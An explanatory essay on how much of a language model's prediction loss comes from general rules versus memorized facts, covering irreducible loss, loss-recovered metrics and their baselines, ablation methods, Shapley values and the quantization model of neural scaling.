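# How much of a language model's loss comes from general rules and how much from memorized content

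## The loss, general rules and stored content

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. The weights can do this by implementing rules that hold across many texts, such as subject-verb agreement, or by storing particular content, such as names, dates and whole passages. Large models do both. How much each contributes is an open question, and apparently no published measurement divides the whole prediction error of a large model between them.

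### Scoring a sentence

Loss is the usual measure of a language model's prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens in a text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. A token's loss is zero if the model was certain of it, 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 6.9 nats if the probability was one in a thousand.

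The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." shows how this works. The probabilities below are made up, but a real model's would have a similar pattern.

| Token | Probability | Cost in nats | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | 0.0005 | 7.60 | very little |
| Curie | 0.5 | 0.69 | a stored name |
| was | 0.2 | 1.61 | grammar |
| born | 0.1 | 2.30 | the habits of biographical prose |
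| in | 0.6 | 0.51 | grammar |
| Warsaw | 0.5 | 0.69 | a stored fact, and grammar |
| . | 0.25 | 1.39 | punctuation |

The total is 14.8 nats and the loss is 2.11 nats per token. More than half of the total comes from the first word.

General rules and a stored fact both reduce the loss on "Warsaw". A model that treated all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely would have a loss of 11.5 nats on this token. Grammar and general habits of prose make a place name likely after "born in", which might raise the probability of "Warsaw" to 0.005 and reduce the loss to 5.3 nats. The stored birthplace then reduces it to 0.69 nats. Rules therefore reduce the loss by 6.2 nats and the fact reduces it by 4.6, so labeling the whole token "memorized" or "rule-governed" leaves out one of the two contributions.

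### The part of the loss that no model can remove

No amount of training would make "Marie" easy to predict, because thousands of other sentences could have started there. The irreducible loss is the part of the loss that no predictor could remove, since the text itself is uncertain. The reducible loss is the rest. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the split as

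L(q) = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p‖q)]

where p is the true distribution of the next token in a given context, q is the model's distribution, and E[ ] is an average over contexts. H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how uncertain the text is. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of predicting with q when the truth is p, and it vanishes only when the two agree. Rules and stored content can lower only the second term.

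Unfortunately nobody has p, so researchers estimate the floor by extrapolation. They train models of many sizes, fit a formula such as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N the number of weights (parameters) and D the number of training tokens, and read off the constant E as the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in 2022 for the runs behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model and got 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the same formula and got 1.82. The original optimizer had stopped too early.

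Better optimization would not necessarily resolve even this apparently small gap of 0.13 nats. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for parameter values that matched each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. The resulting estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Estimating E takes the same kind of extrapolation to its limit, so a fitted value of E deserves little trust on its own.

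The estimated irreducible loss also depends on the formula used. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the Chinchilla formula gives program code a substantial irreducible loss, while the Farseer formula gives it one near zero. The paper argues that the irreducible loss should be low because a long context almost never occurs twice in a finite dataset, so exactly one token follows it and the empirical entropy is zero. This holds for the fixed dataset but not for new text, where the continuation of a unique context can still be uncertain. A model that reached zero loss by exploiting unique contexts would have memorized its training data, and the purpose here is to separate memorization from general rules.

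A constant term that improves a fit is weak evidence of a real floor. One example comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A large enough sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the true floor of its error is zero. Yet *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the fitted curves were substantially worse without a constant term.

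A model's average loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text, so measuring the loss gives only an upper bound on that entropy. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports the loss of several open models on English text as the context gets longer. On web text, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, and a growing fraction of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. On poetry, the loss seemed to level off.

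Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for web text from August 2026, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334, and call it the most important limitation of their results. (A byte is roughly one English character, so these figures are not comparable with nats per token.) Their tests imply a loss of about 0.49 nats per byte for Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The reducible part, which is the loss above the floor, would then be 35% of the total at the central estimate and between 32% and 47% across the range. Any estimate of the share of reducible loss that comes from rules is subject to this uncertainty, in addition to any error in measuring the rules.

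### Three grades of content

Verbatim recitation is at one extreme, where the model reproduces a particular training passage word for word, such as the text of a common software licence. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical test, which feeds the model the first 32 tokens of a passage, always takes the most probable next token, and checks whether the 32 generated tokens match the passage exactly.

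A general rule, at the other extreme, is a computation that gives correct predictions for many inputs, including unseen ones, and has a description much shorter than a list of the cases. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains a request for 2^100 and the 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply can produce those digits without storing them. Correct output alone doesn't show whether the model computed the answer or stored it, so a model may be able to reproduce a passage it hasn't stored.

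A stored fact falls between a general rule and a recited passage. It is a specific association that doesn't follow from any rule, but the model can use it in many wordings, including in sentences it has never seen. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that Paris is the capital of France.

This middle grade makes a two-way division hard. Suppose that Curie's birthplace comes up in 20 different wordings ("the Warsaw-born physicist", a quiz question, a table of laureates) and that having the fact available lowers the loss by 4.6 nats each time. A model with the fact but no general machinery for handling wordings would save 4.6 nats, on the one wording where it learned the fact. A model with the machinery but not the fact would save nothing, and a model with both would save 92 nats. How the 92 nats are divided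 depends on which component is counted first. If the fact is counted first, it is credited with 4.6 nats and the machinery with the other 87.4. If the machinery is counted first, it is credited with nothing and the fact with all 92. Both calculations are correct. One can average over the two orders, but the average is a convention for dividing the credit and measures nothing further about the model.

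General rules and memorized content are also entangled inside trained networks. *Reason to Rote* (2025) compares the circuits, or sets of internal connections, that a model uses for examples it generalizes to with those it uses for noisy training examples it has memorized. On one reasoning task, the generalization circuits appeared to be subsets of the memorization circuits. The model used the general computation even to produce its memorized wrong answers. The noisy examples were deliberately corrupted, so the result may not hold for ordinary facts, but it doesn't support the idea that rules and storage occupy separate parts of the network.

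### Rare and memorized are different properties

People often speak as if frequent patterns were rules and rare ones were memorized, partly because some words are so much more common than others. By Zipf's law, the r-th most common word occurs roughly 1/r times as often as the most common one. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words that follows the law exactly, the top 100 words make up 43% of all text. The 90,000 least common words still make up 19%, though none of them accounts for more than one word in 120,000.

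That long tail of individually rare items is sizeable, but rarity doesn't settle how a model handles an item. All four combinations occur:

| | A rule covers it | It has to be stored |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | "she walks" rather than "she walk" | the past tense of "go" is "went"; the capital of France |
| Rare | the sum of two particular nine-digit numbers; the plural of a newly coined noun | the birthplace of a minor official |

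A short procedure gives the sum of two nine-digit numbers, even if that sum has never appeared in print. No modern rule derives "went" from "go", so the form has to be memorized, although it is one of the most common verb forms in English.

Eichin and colleagues studied passages that Pythia models reproduce word for word, separating those with more than five copies in the training data from those with five or fewer. They compared each group with passages of the same frequency that the models do not reproduce. So having more than five copies is neither necessary nor sufficient for memorization. In their explanation, updates from the rest of the training data tended to erase the often-repeated passages, which therefore needed repetition to stay memorized, but interfered little with the rare ones. Because they chose the groups in advance and included only 32 passages in each, the study shows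 that both kinds of memorized passage exist but not how common each is.

Stopping training early does not separate general rules from memorized content. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, much of the memorization was in place by training step 10,000, about when the score on a test of basic grammar reached its first plateau.

Frequency can also mislead in the opposite direction. Merullo and colleagues edited a model to suppress recitation, then tested its factual recall. Its accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed, while its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. Their ordering of relations by frequency is only rough. But no rule yields either kind of fact, so an analyst who treated everything that survived the edit as general would mistake memorized facts about well-known capitals and cities for rules.

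### Four quantities called "the share"

A claim that a model mostly memorizes, or that it mostly uses general rules, could refer to at least four quantities. The first is the share of the drop in loss, measured from some baseline, that comes from each source, memorized content or general rules. The second is the share of the weights, or of the bits of information in them, that each source takes up. The third is the share of tokens that each source helps to predict. The fourth is the share of tasks that the model can still do after someone removes the memorized content.

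A toy example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that in every 1,000 tokens, rules improve the prediction of 900 by 1 nat each, and stored facts improve the other 100 by 6 nats each. The rules take 10 million bits to write down, and the language model stores a million facts at 30 bits each. A test suite has 20 tasks, three of which need stored facts.

| Quantity | Rules | Stored facts | Stored share |
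|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens improved, per 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Nats saved, per 1,000 tokens | 900 | 600 | 40% |
| Bits of description | 10 million | 30 million | 75% |
| Tasks | 17 | 3 | 15% |

For this one model, "mostly rules" and "mostly storage" are both defensible.

Real results show the same pattern. The edit by Merullo and colleagues cut a 7-billion-parameter model's exact recitation of a set of memorized passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rose from 19.04 to 22.84 on a general corpus, an increase of 0.18 nats per token, or about 6% of the loss. Logical reasoning tests kept 95% to 106% of their original scores, but arithmetic tests kept only 66% to 74%. The edit seems to have removed nearly everything stored if we look only at recitation, but very little of anything if we look only at the loss. The arithmetic result fits neither conclusion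 well, because arithmetic is a textbook example of something that a rule covers. The model may have stored many of its sums, or it may have computed them with mechanisms so specialized that the edit damaged them along with the stored content. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### What the answer would mean for reverse engineering

Much of the interest in this question comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights what algorithm the network runs. A complete description of that algorithm would let someone reproduce the model's predictions without the model. If nearly all of the model's predictive accuracy comes from general rules, the description could in principle be far shorter than the weights, and people might hope to read it.

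Stored content has no short description. Take a table that assigns each of a million people to one of 1,000 towns, all equally likely. There are 1,000 to the power of a million such tables, so specifying one takes about 10 million bits. Almost none of them has a much shorter description, however good the interpreter's tools are. Real birthplaces are less random, since large cities are over-represented and surnames correlate with country, so they take fewer bits to specify, but the total still grows with the number of facts. After trying to trace how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind devoted the fourth post of its series on factual recall to what kinds of explanation are possible for pure memorization.

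For this purpose, the share of bits matters, and the loss can be a poor guide to it. In the toy model above, an account of the rules alone would take 10 million bits and recover 60% of the loss reduction, while a complete account would take 40 million bits. One could shorten the human-readable part by describing only how the model looks facts up and attaching the table as an appendix. Whether that counts as understanding the model depends partly on what the understanding is for, but a complete account would still have to include the table.

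## How a share of the loss is computed and why the baseline decides the figure

Researchers can test an explanation of part of a model by building it. They swap the part for the computation that the explanation describes, run this replacement model on ordinary text and measure its loss. The usual score is the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_replacement) / (L_baseline − L_model)

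A score of 1 means the replacement predicts as well as the original model, 0 means it does no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it does worse. The choice of baseline affects the score a great deal, but uncertainty about the size of the irreducible loss doesn't, because that loss is part of all three losses and cancels out.

### One replacement, four scores

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token and its replacement has a loss of 3.3. These losses and those of the baselines below are made up for illustration. The one exception is uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, whose loss is ln 50,000 = 10.82 nats per token. The word-frequency baseline assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, whatever the context. The bigram model predicts each token from the previous one alone. The last baseline is a smaller transformer, the type of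 network behind nearly all current language models.

| Baseline | Loss of the baseline | Loss recovered by the replacement | The baseline's own score against uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 10.82 | 96% | 0% |
| Word frequencies | 7.5 | 93% | 42% |
| Bigram model | 5.5 | 88% | 68% |
| Smaller transformer | 3.4 | 25% | 95% |

The replacement's loss is 0.3 nats higher than the model's in every row, so its score is 1 − 0.3/(L_baseline − 3.0), which rises as the baseline gets worse. The 96% is weak evidence of understanding, because a separately trained smaller transformer, which explains nothing about the larger one, would score 95% on the same scale (last column). A table of word pairs would score 68%.

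The baseline also affects how much of an improvement counts as stored content. When the baseline is uniform guessing, the stored birthplace accounts for 4.6 of the 10.8 nats saved on "Warsaw" in the sentence about Marie Curie, or 43%. When the baseline is a model that already has the grammar, the birthplace accounts for all 4.6 nats saved.

An average also doesn't show which tokens the missing 0.3 nats come from. The replacement could be 0.3 nats worse on every token, or it could match the model on 95% of tokens and be 6 nats worse on the other 5%. A stored fact can easily lower the loss by several nats on the tokens it helps predict. So a replacement with all of the model's general rules but few of its rarer facts could score 96% against uniform guessing, and so could one that had all of the facts but was missing some of the rules.

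### Training compute as the unit

An alternative to a percentage of loss is the percentage of the original model's total training compute (the arithmetic operations used in training) that the model needed to reach the replacement's loss on held-out text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls this measure pretraining compute recovered.

To continue the example, assume that the irreducible loss is 1.7 nats and that the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. If c is the fraction of the full training compute, then

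L(c) = 1.7 + 1.3 × c^(−0.05)

This gives 3.0 nats at c = 1. Solving L(c) = 3.3 gives c = (1.3/1.6)^20, or about 0.016. So the replacement that recovered 93% of the loss, measured against a word-frequency baseline, recovers about 1.6% of the compute.

| Compute used | Loss | Loss recovered against word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.05 | 99% |
| 10% | 3.16 | 96% |
| 1% | 3.34 | 93% |
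| 0.1% | 3.54 | 88% |

The two measures differ so much because the learning curve is nearly flat at the end. Most of the drop in loss comes very early in training, and the second half of the compute lowers the loss by only 0.05 nats, so a small gap in loss near the end corresponds to a very large gap in compute. The same thing happens in real models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports a GPT-4 autoencoder that scores 98.2% on loss recovered, using a baseline that sets the activations to zero, but 10% on pretraining compute.

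Compute recovered also has weaknesses. With an exponent of −0.15 instead of −0.05, the replacement in the example would recover 25% of the compute. With the original exponent but an irreducible loss of 2.0 nats instead of 1.7, it would recover 0.5%. Uncertainty about the irreducible loss therefore makes any value computed from a fitted formula uncertain too.

Reading the compute off the model's real training curve avoids the formula but slightly changes the comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes the measure as the relative compute needed to train a language model with a comparable loss, which suggests a separate, finished model. A checkpoint saved partway through a run usually has a higher loss than a finished model trained with the same compute, because training runs normally end by shrinking the weight updates. The original model therefore needs more compute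 to reach a given loss than a dedicated smaller run would, so the replacement gets a higher percentage.

In either version, the measure matches a replacement to a checkpoint by loss alone. A replacement with the same loss as an early checkpoint may encode different knowledge and make different mistakes. Few papers report compute recovered, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out, so most published scores are percentages of loss.

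### How high a percentage has to be

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and Oliver Habryka, Buck Shlegeris objected to scoring an explanation against mean ablation, which replaces the output of a part of the model with its average. He said that on this scale GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, is already most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation could therefore get a very high score without explaining any of what makes GPT-4 smart.

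Greenblatt estimated that replacing GPT-4 with an explanation that recovers less than 98% of the loss, relative to a word-frequency or bigram baseline, degrades it to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He proposed finding where the replacement's absolute loss falls on the curve of loss against training compute, and thought that about 99% was the right threshold for large models. He called this napkin math and said he should double-check the 98%, so both figures are rough estimates. The made-up curve above happens to give a similar answer, since 99% of the loss there corresponds to half of the compute, but a steeper curve would give a lower threshold.

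Nanda asked whether it would help to report the percentage of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 instead. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the metric and leaves open how high the percentage has to be. The arithmetic is correct, since 96% and 25% describe the same replacement in the example, but a reader who sees only the 25% is much less likely to conclude that the work is nearly finished.

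Nanda had a better objection. He argued that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, not from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. If so, an explanation with a mediocre overall score could still cover the places that matter. Greenblatt had already allowed for this possibility but pointed out, correctly I think, that the metric can't show whether it has happened.

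This suggests testing explanations on tasks where the weaker model fails. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, argued in the comments that if sparse autoencoders are judged by how well they explain narrow tasks, their performance on the full distribution of text doesn't matter. Greenblatt agreed in principle. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* includes a list of hopes, which a commenter attributes to Greenblatt, with an example from APPS, a set of programming problems. If GPT-4 solves 50% of the interview-level problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, an explanation that solves up to 40% would be impressive. But this may be about as hard as recovering more than 98% of the loss on web text, because solving such problems uses so much of the model.

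Conmy also suggested that a new model's safety-relevant capabilities might appear in a sudden jump. A replacement could then increase the average loss by more than the gap between two model generations and still keep the new capabilities. Greenblatt understood the intuition but doubted that it would make a qualitative difference.

John Wentworth and Rohin Shah disagreed about what the unexplained remainder consists of. Wentworth thought 99% was a reasonable everyday standard, current methods were primitive, and researchers should keep working on the remainder until they met that standard. Shah replied that reaching 99% with existing methods means including a large fraction of the model, so the explanation is no longer sparse. He guessed that the remainder reflects real messiness in the model that better methods wouldn't remove, though he doubted that interpretability needs 99% to be useful.

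Stored content would be one reason to agree with Shah. If the last few percent consist largely of separate facts, each useful on a few tokens, no method can reach 99% without listing a great many of them. But we can't tell from the percentage alone whether the remainder comes from such facts or from a general mechanism that nobody has found yet.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reported loss recovered against zero ablation, which sets the activations to zero. In April 2024, Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on the Alignment Forum that zero ablation completely destroys the loss in his experiments. He wrote that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this metric while explaining only a tiny fraction of its capabilities. He suggested reporting the equivalent loss of compute efficiency.

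Nanda, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the zero baseline was "pretty sketchy" and said he preferred mean ablation. He added that the choice didn't matter for this paper, which only compared two kinds of autoencoder. For a given model, location in the model and baseline, the score is a linear function of the replacement's loss, so changing the baseline can't change the ranking. It does change the scores themselves, which is a problem when someone reads one as the share of the model that the autoencoder explains.

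Conmy, another co-author, said they had used zero ablation mostly for continuity with earlier work by Anthropic, and because a mean baseline requires choosing which data to average over. He objected that the compute measure requires facts about smaller language models, which take a lot of compute to obtain, and that it doesn't transfer well between locations. Splicing an autoencoder into an attention layer hardly affects the loss, while splicing one into the residual stream (the running total that all layers read from and add to) affects it most. Gao answered that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one, and that the second problem applies to any metric based on reconstruction, since different parts of a model carry different amounts of important information. Conmy then withdrew the second objection. The updated paper lists the raw losses so that readers can apply whatever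 scale they like, which is probably the most useful outcome of the exchange.

### What to put in place of a removed part

Zero and mean ablation are two of several ways to remove a part of a model, and the choice between them is another choice of baseline. A network can't run with a hole in it, so some value has to stand in for the missing output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main options:

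- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the output that the part produced on another, randomly chosen input.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a neutral version of the same input, such as the same sentence with different names.
- Optimal ablation, which they introduce, uses the constant that does the least damage.

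They distinguish two ways in which a stand-in value can raise the loss. Deletion removes the information that the part carried about the current input, which is the effect a measure of importance should capture. Spoofing inserts false information. A resampled value may lead later layers to treat a sentence about Paris as one about Oslo, or it may conflict with information from other parts and produce internal states that never occurred in training.

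The zero, mean, resample and optimal methods all delete everything, because the stand-in value doesn't depend on the current input. They differ only in how much spoofing they add. Optimal ablation chooses

a* = argmin_a E[ℒ(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

where M(X) is the full model's prediction on input X, M_A(X, a) is its prediction when part A outputs the constant a, and ℒ measures the difference between the two. No other stand-in that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. A random stand-in is a mixture of constants, and the average damage of a mixture can't be lower than the damage of the best constant in it. Any extra damage from the other three methods must therefore be spoofing.

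Most of the damage measured by zero, resampling and mean ablation can come from the replacement values they use. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and MLP blocks that make up the layers of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median unit, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Its ranking of the units was also the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation. These results come from a single narrow task and measure distance from the full model's predictions rather than loss on real text, so the ratios may not carry over to a general corpus.

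To see how ratios like these affect a score, suppose that removing one part raises the loss by 0.10 nats with optimal ablation and by correspondingly more with the other methods, and that replacing the part with an explanation still raises the loss by 0.05 nats.

| Stand-in that serves as the baseline | Cost of removing the part, in nats | Loss recovered by the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.90 | 94% |
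| Resampled | 0.56 | 91% |
| Mean | 0.30 | 83% |
| Optimal constant | 0.10 | 50% |

An explanation that misses half of what the part contributes can thus score 94%. Most of the 0.90 nats in the first row is damage from forcing in a zero where the network doesn't normally receive one, and the explanation scores higher because it avoids that damage. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses a mean baseline and calls it more stringent than the zero baseline used in most other work, which fits this pattern.

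Spoofing also bears on a dispute between Nanda and Shlegeris. Nanda suggested that some of the performance lost in such experiments comes from clumsy ablations that push the model into unfamiliar states, while Shlegeris didn't see why the error wouldn't come from a wrong explanation. Li and Janson's results support Nanda for removals but don't settle the question for replacements, where a wrong explanation can also pass false information to later layers. Greenblatt was open in theory to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation. This might separate the two causes, but it could also teach the model to make up for what the explanation lacks.

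Optimal ablation also has problems. Even the best constant may convey some false information, so a little spoofing can remain. Because the constant is fitted to a particular task, it can also carry whatever that task's inputs all have in common. If every sentence in a test needs a name next, a part that only signals "a name comes next" could look useless, because a constant works equally well.

### Why shares need not add up

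Even with a perfect method of removal, the contributions of parts measured separately may not add up to their combined contribution. Suppose that parts A and B both supply the same fact, that either is enough, and that the loss rises by 1 nat if both are removed. Removing only A does not change the loss, and neither does removing only B. Testing the parts one at a time therefore gives each a contribution of zero, although together they account for 1 nat.

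When a prediction instead needs both parts, such as a stored birthplace and the mechanism that handles different wordings, removing either one raises the loss by the full nat, and the two increases add up to 200% of the benefit. Nanda mentioned similar arrangements among attention heads, where one head may partly cancel another or reinforce an earlier one as a secondary role.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members, produces shares that do add up. It adds the parts in every possible order, records how much each part improves the result when it joins, and averages over the orders. For part i among a set N of n parts,

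φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the reduction in loss when only the parts in S are present. In the Curie example, which has only two orders, the fact's Shapley value is the average of 4.6 and 92, or 48.3 nats, and the machinery gets the other 43.7.

The shares add up, but very different mechanisms can have the same ones:

| How A and B work | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Shapley values of A and B |
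|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each helps separately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The Shapley value of A matches the effect of removing A only in the last row. Someone who wants to know whether a model could do without its stored facts needs to know how much the loss rises when they are removed, but the Shapley value averages that rise with other contributions.

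Exact Shapley values also require too much computation for a whole network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2^144 subsets to test, or about 2 × 10^43. Researchers can estimate the average from a random sample of orderings of the heads, but each test still requires something to replace the missing heads' outputs, so the result also depends on the kind of ablation.

The values also depend on how the analyst divides the model into parts. In the case where either A or B is enough, suppose B consists of two units that could each do the job alone. If the analyst lists these units separately, there are three interchangeable parts, and A's share falls from one half to one third even though the model hasn't changed. If A is a general rule and the two units are stored copies of its result, the share of the loss credited to rules falls too.

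## Theories that derive the loss from a long tail of rare patterns

Text has a long tail of rare patterns. If networks learn the common patterns first, the frequencies of the patterns should determine how fast the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Several theories turn this idea into formulas that researchers can compare with measured losses.

### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to reconcile the smooth fall in average loss as models grow with the often abrupt appearance of particular abilities. The average loss follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to the model's size raised to a fixed negative power. The paper hypothesizes that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta, or more plainly skills, each of which the network either has or lacks. A quantum might retrieve a fact,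 carry out an algorithm or do something else that helps prediction.

Number the skills from the most used to the least used. Suppose that each token depends on exactly one skill, and that the share of tokens that depend on skill k is

p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(1+α), the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k, makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that a token costs b nats if the model lacks the skill and a smaller amount, a, if the model has it. A network with the n most frequent skills then has a loss of

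L_n = a + (b − a) × Σ over k > n of p_k

For large n, an integral approximates the sum:

Σ over k > n of p_k ≈ n^−α / (α ζ(1+α))

The constant a is the irreducible loss, so the reducible loss falls as n^−α.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 on the Pythia models. With α = 0.08, ζ(1+α) is 13.1 and the formula gives these values:

| Skills learned | Share of tokens that use the last of them | Reducible loss that remains |
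|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 13 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 55% |
| 1 million | 1 in 40 million | 32% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 69 billion | 18% |

Halving the remaining loss requires about 5,800 (2^(1/0.08)) times as many skills, so a network with a million skills would need 5.8 billion. A description of the network that lists its skills would have to grow by the same factor.

Two more assumptions connect skills to the size of the model and the dataset. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters can learn a number of skills proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α. If a network needs τ examples to learn a skill, training on D tokens is enough to learn every skill for which D × p_k is at least τ. The number of skills learned then grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). For instance, a network trained on 300 billion tokens,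 about as many as the Pythia models, would learn 6.5 million skills if each took 1,000 examples.

This derivation relies on strong assumptions. Skills have to be discrete and independent, networks have to learn them strictly in order of frequency, and every skill has to take up the same capacity, whether it is recalling a birthplace or doing long division. The assumption that every skill reduces the loss by the same amount per use is easier to relax. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues suppose instead that a model without the relevant skill predicts a token from its overall frequency, and that a model with the skill predicts it with certainty. Rare skills then reduce the loss more per use than common ones. The loss still approximately follows a power law, but with a heavier tail. With α = 0.08, about 63% of the loss would remain after the model had learned a million skills.

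### Looking for skills in trained networks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. Each input specifies one of 500 subtasks and contains 100 random bits. The correct answer is whether the sum of three of those bits is odd or even, and the subtask determines which three. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. The exponents differed somewhat from the predictions. For loss against training steps, the exponent was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because the networks learned many subtasks faster than expected. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work when the data has exactly the structure the theory requires.

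The results on real text are less clear. Across about 10 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, the corpus that the Pythia models trained on, the models' loss was close to zero on most tokens. The average loss came mainly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as expected if they depend on a single skill, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size.

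To find the skills, they compared gradients. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how a small change in each weight would affect that loss, so two tokens with similar gradients probably depend on similar mechanisms in the model. They took 10,000 tokens on which the smallest Pythia model had a loss below 0.1 nats, leaving out those it could have copied from earlier in the text, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many of the clusters made sense, including one that contained the next number in various sequences. Most clusters consisted of repeated instances of a single token, usually predicted for the same reason each time.

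If the theory is right, cluster sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues count this as rough agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and they call the result tentative. Their caution is justified, because the same procedure gave about −1.1 on the artificial data, where the true exponent was −1.4.

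The clustered sample of 10,000 tokens also contains little of the tail, because with α = 0.08 only one token in 23,000 uses the thousandth most common skill. Michaud and colleagues selected tokens that the model already predicts well, which left out the tokens that make up most of the loss. The clusters are decent evidence that a small model reuses some mechanisms across many contexts, but they provide very little evidence about a tail of millions of rare skills.

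Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested the theory outside language, on networks that learn board games by playing against themselves. The frequencies of the positions these networks reach also follow a power law. As the theory predicts, the networks judged frequent Connect Four positions more accurately than rare ones. The frequent positions aren't easier, since they tend to come early in a game and a conventional solver needs far more time to evaluate them. Frequency itself therefore seems to improve accuracy.

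But accuracy declined smoothly with rank, whereas the quantization model predicts a step, with low error on everything the network has learned and high error on the rest. Neumann and Gros think the decline is smooth because board positions are not independent skills. That is plausible, and the same is surely true of sentences. They also varied how randomly the networks chose their moves. The exponents of position frequency and playing strength changed together, but not in the linear relation that the theory predicts.

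### Skills that compete during training

In the quantization model, a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two odd-or-even tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the frequent one. They call this the Domino effect.

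The proposed explanation is the Geometry model, in which each skill corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's weights. A skill's level is the distance the weights have moved in that direction since training began. Plain gradient descent works on all skills at once, in proportion to their gradients. An optimizer called SignGD instead uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. The most frequent skill determines nearly all of these signs until the network has learned it, and then the next most frequent skill determines them. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, behaves somewhere between the two.

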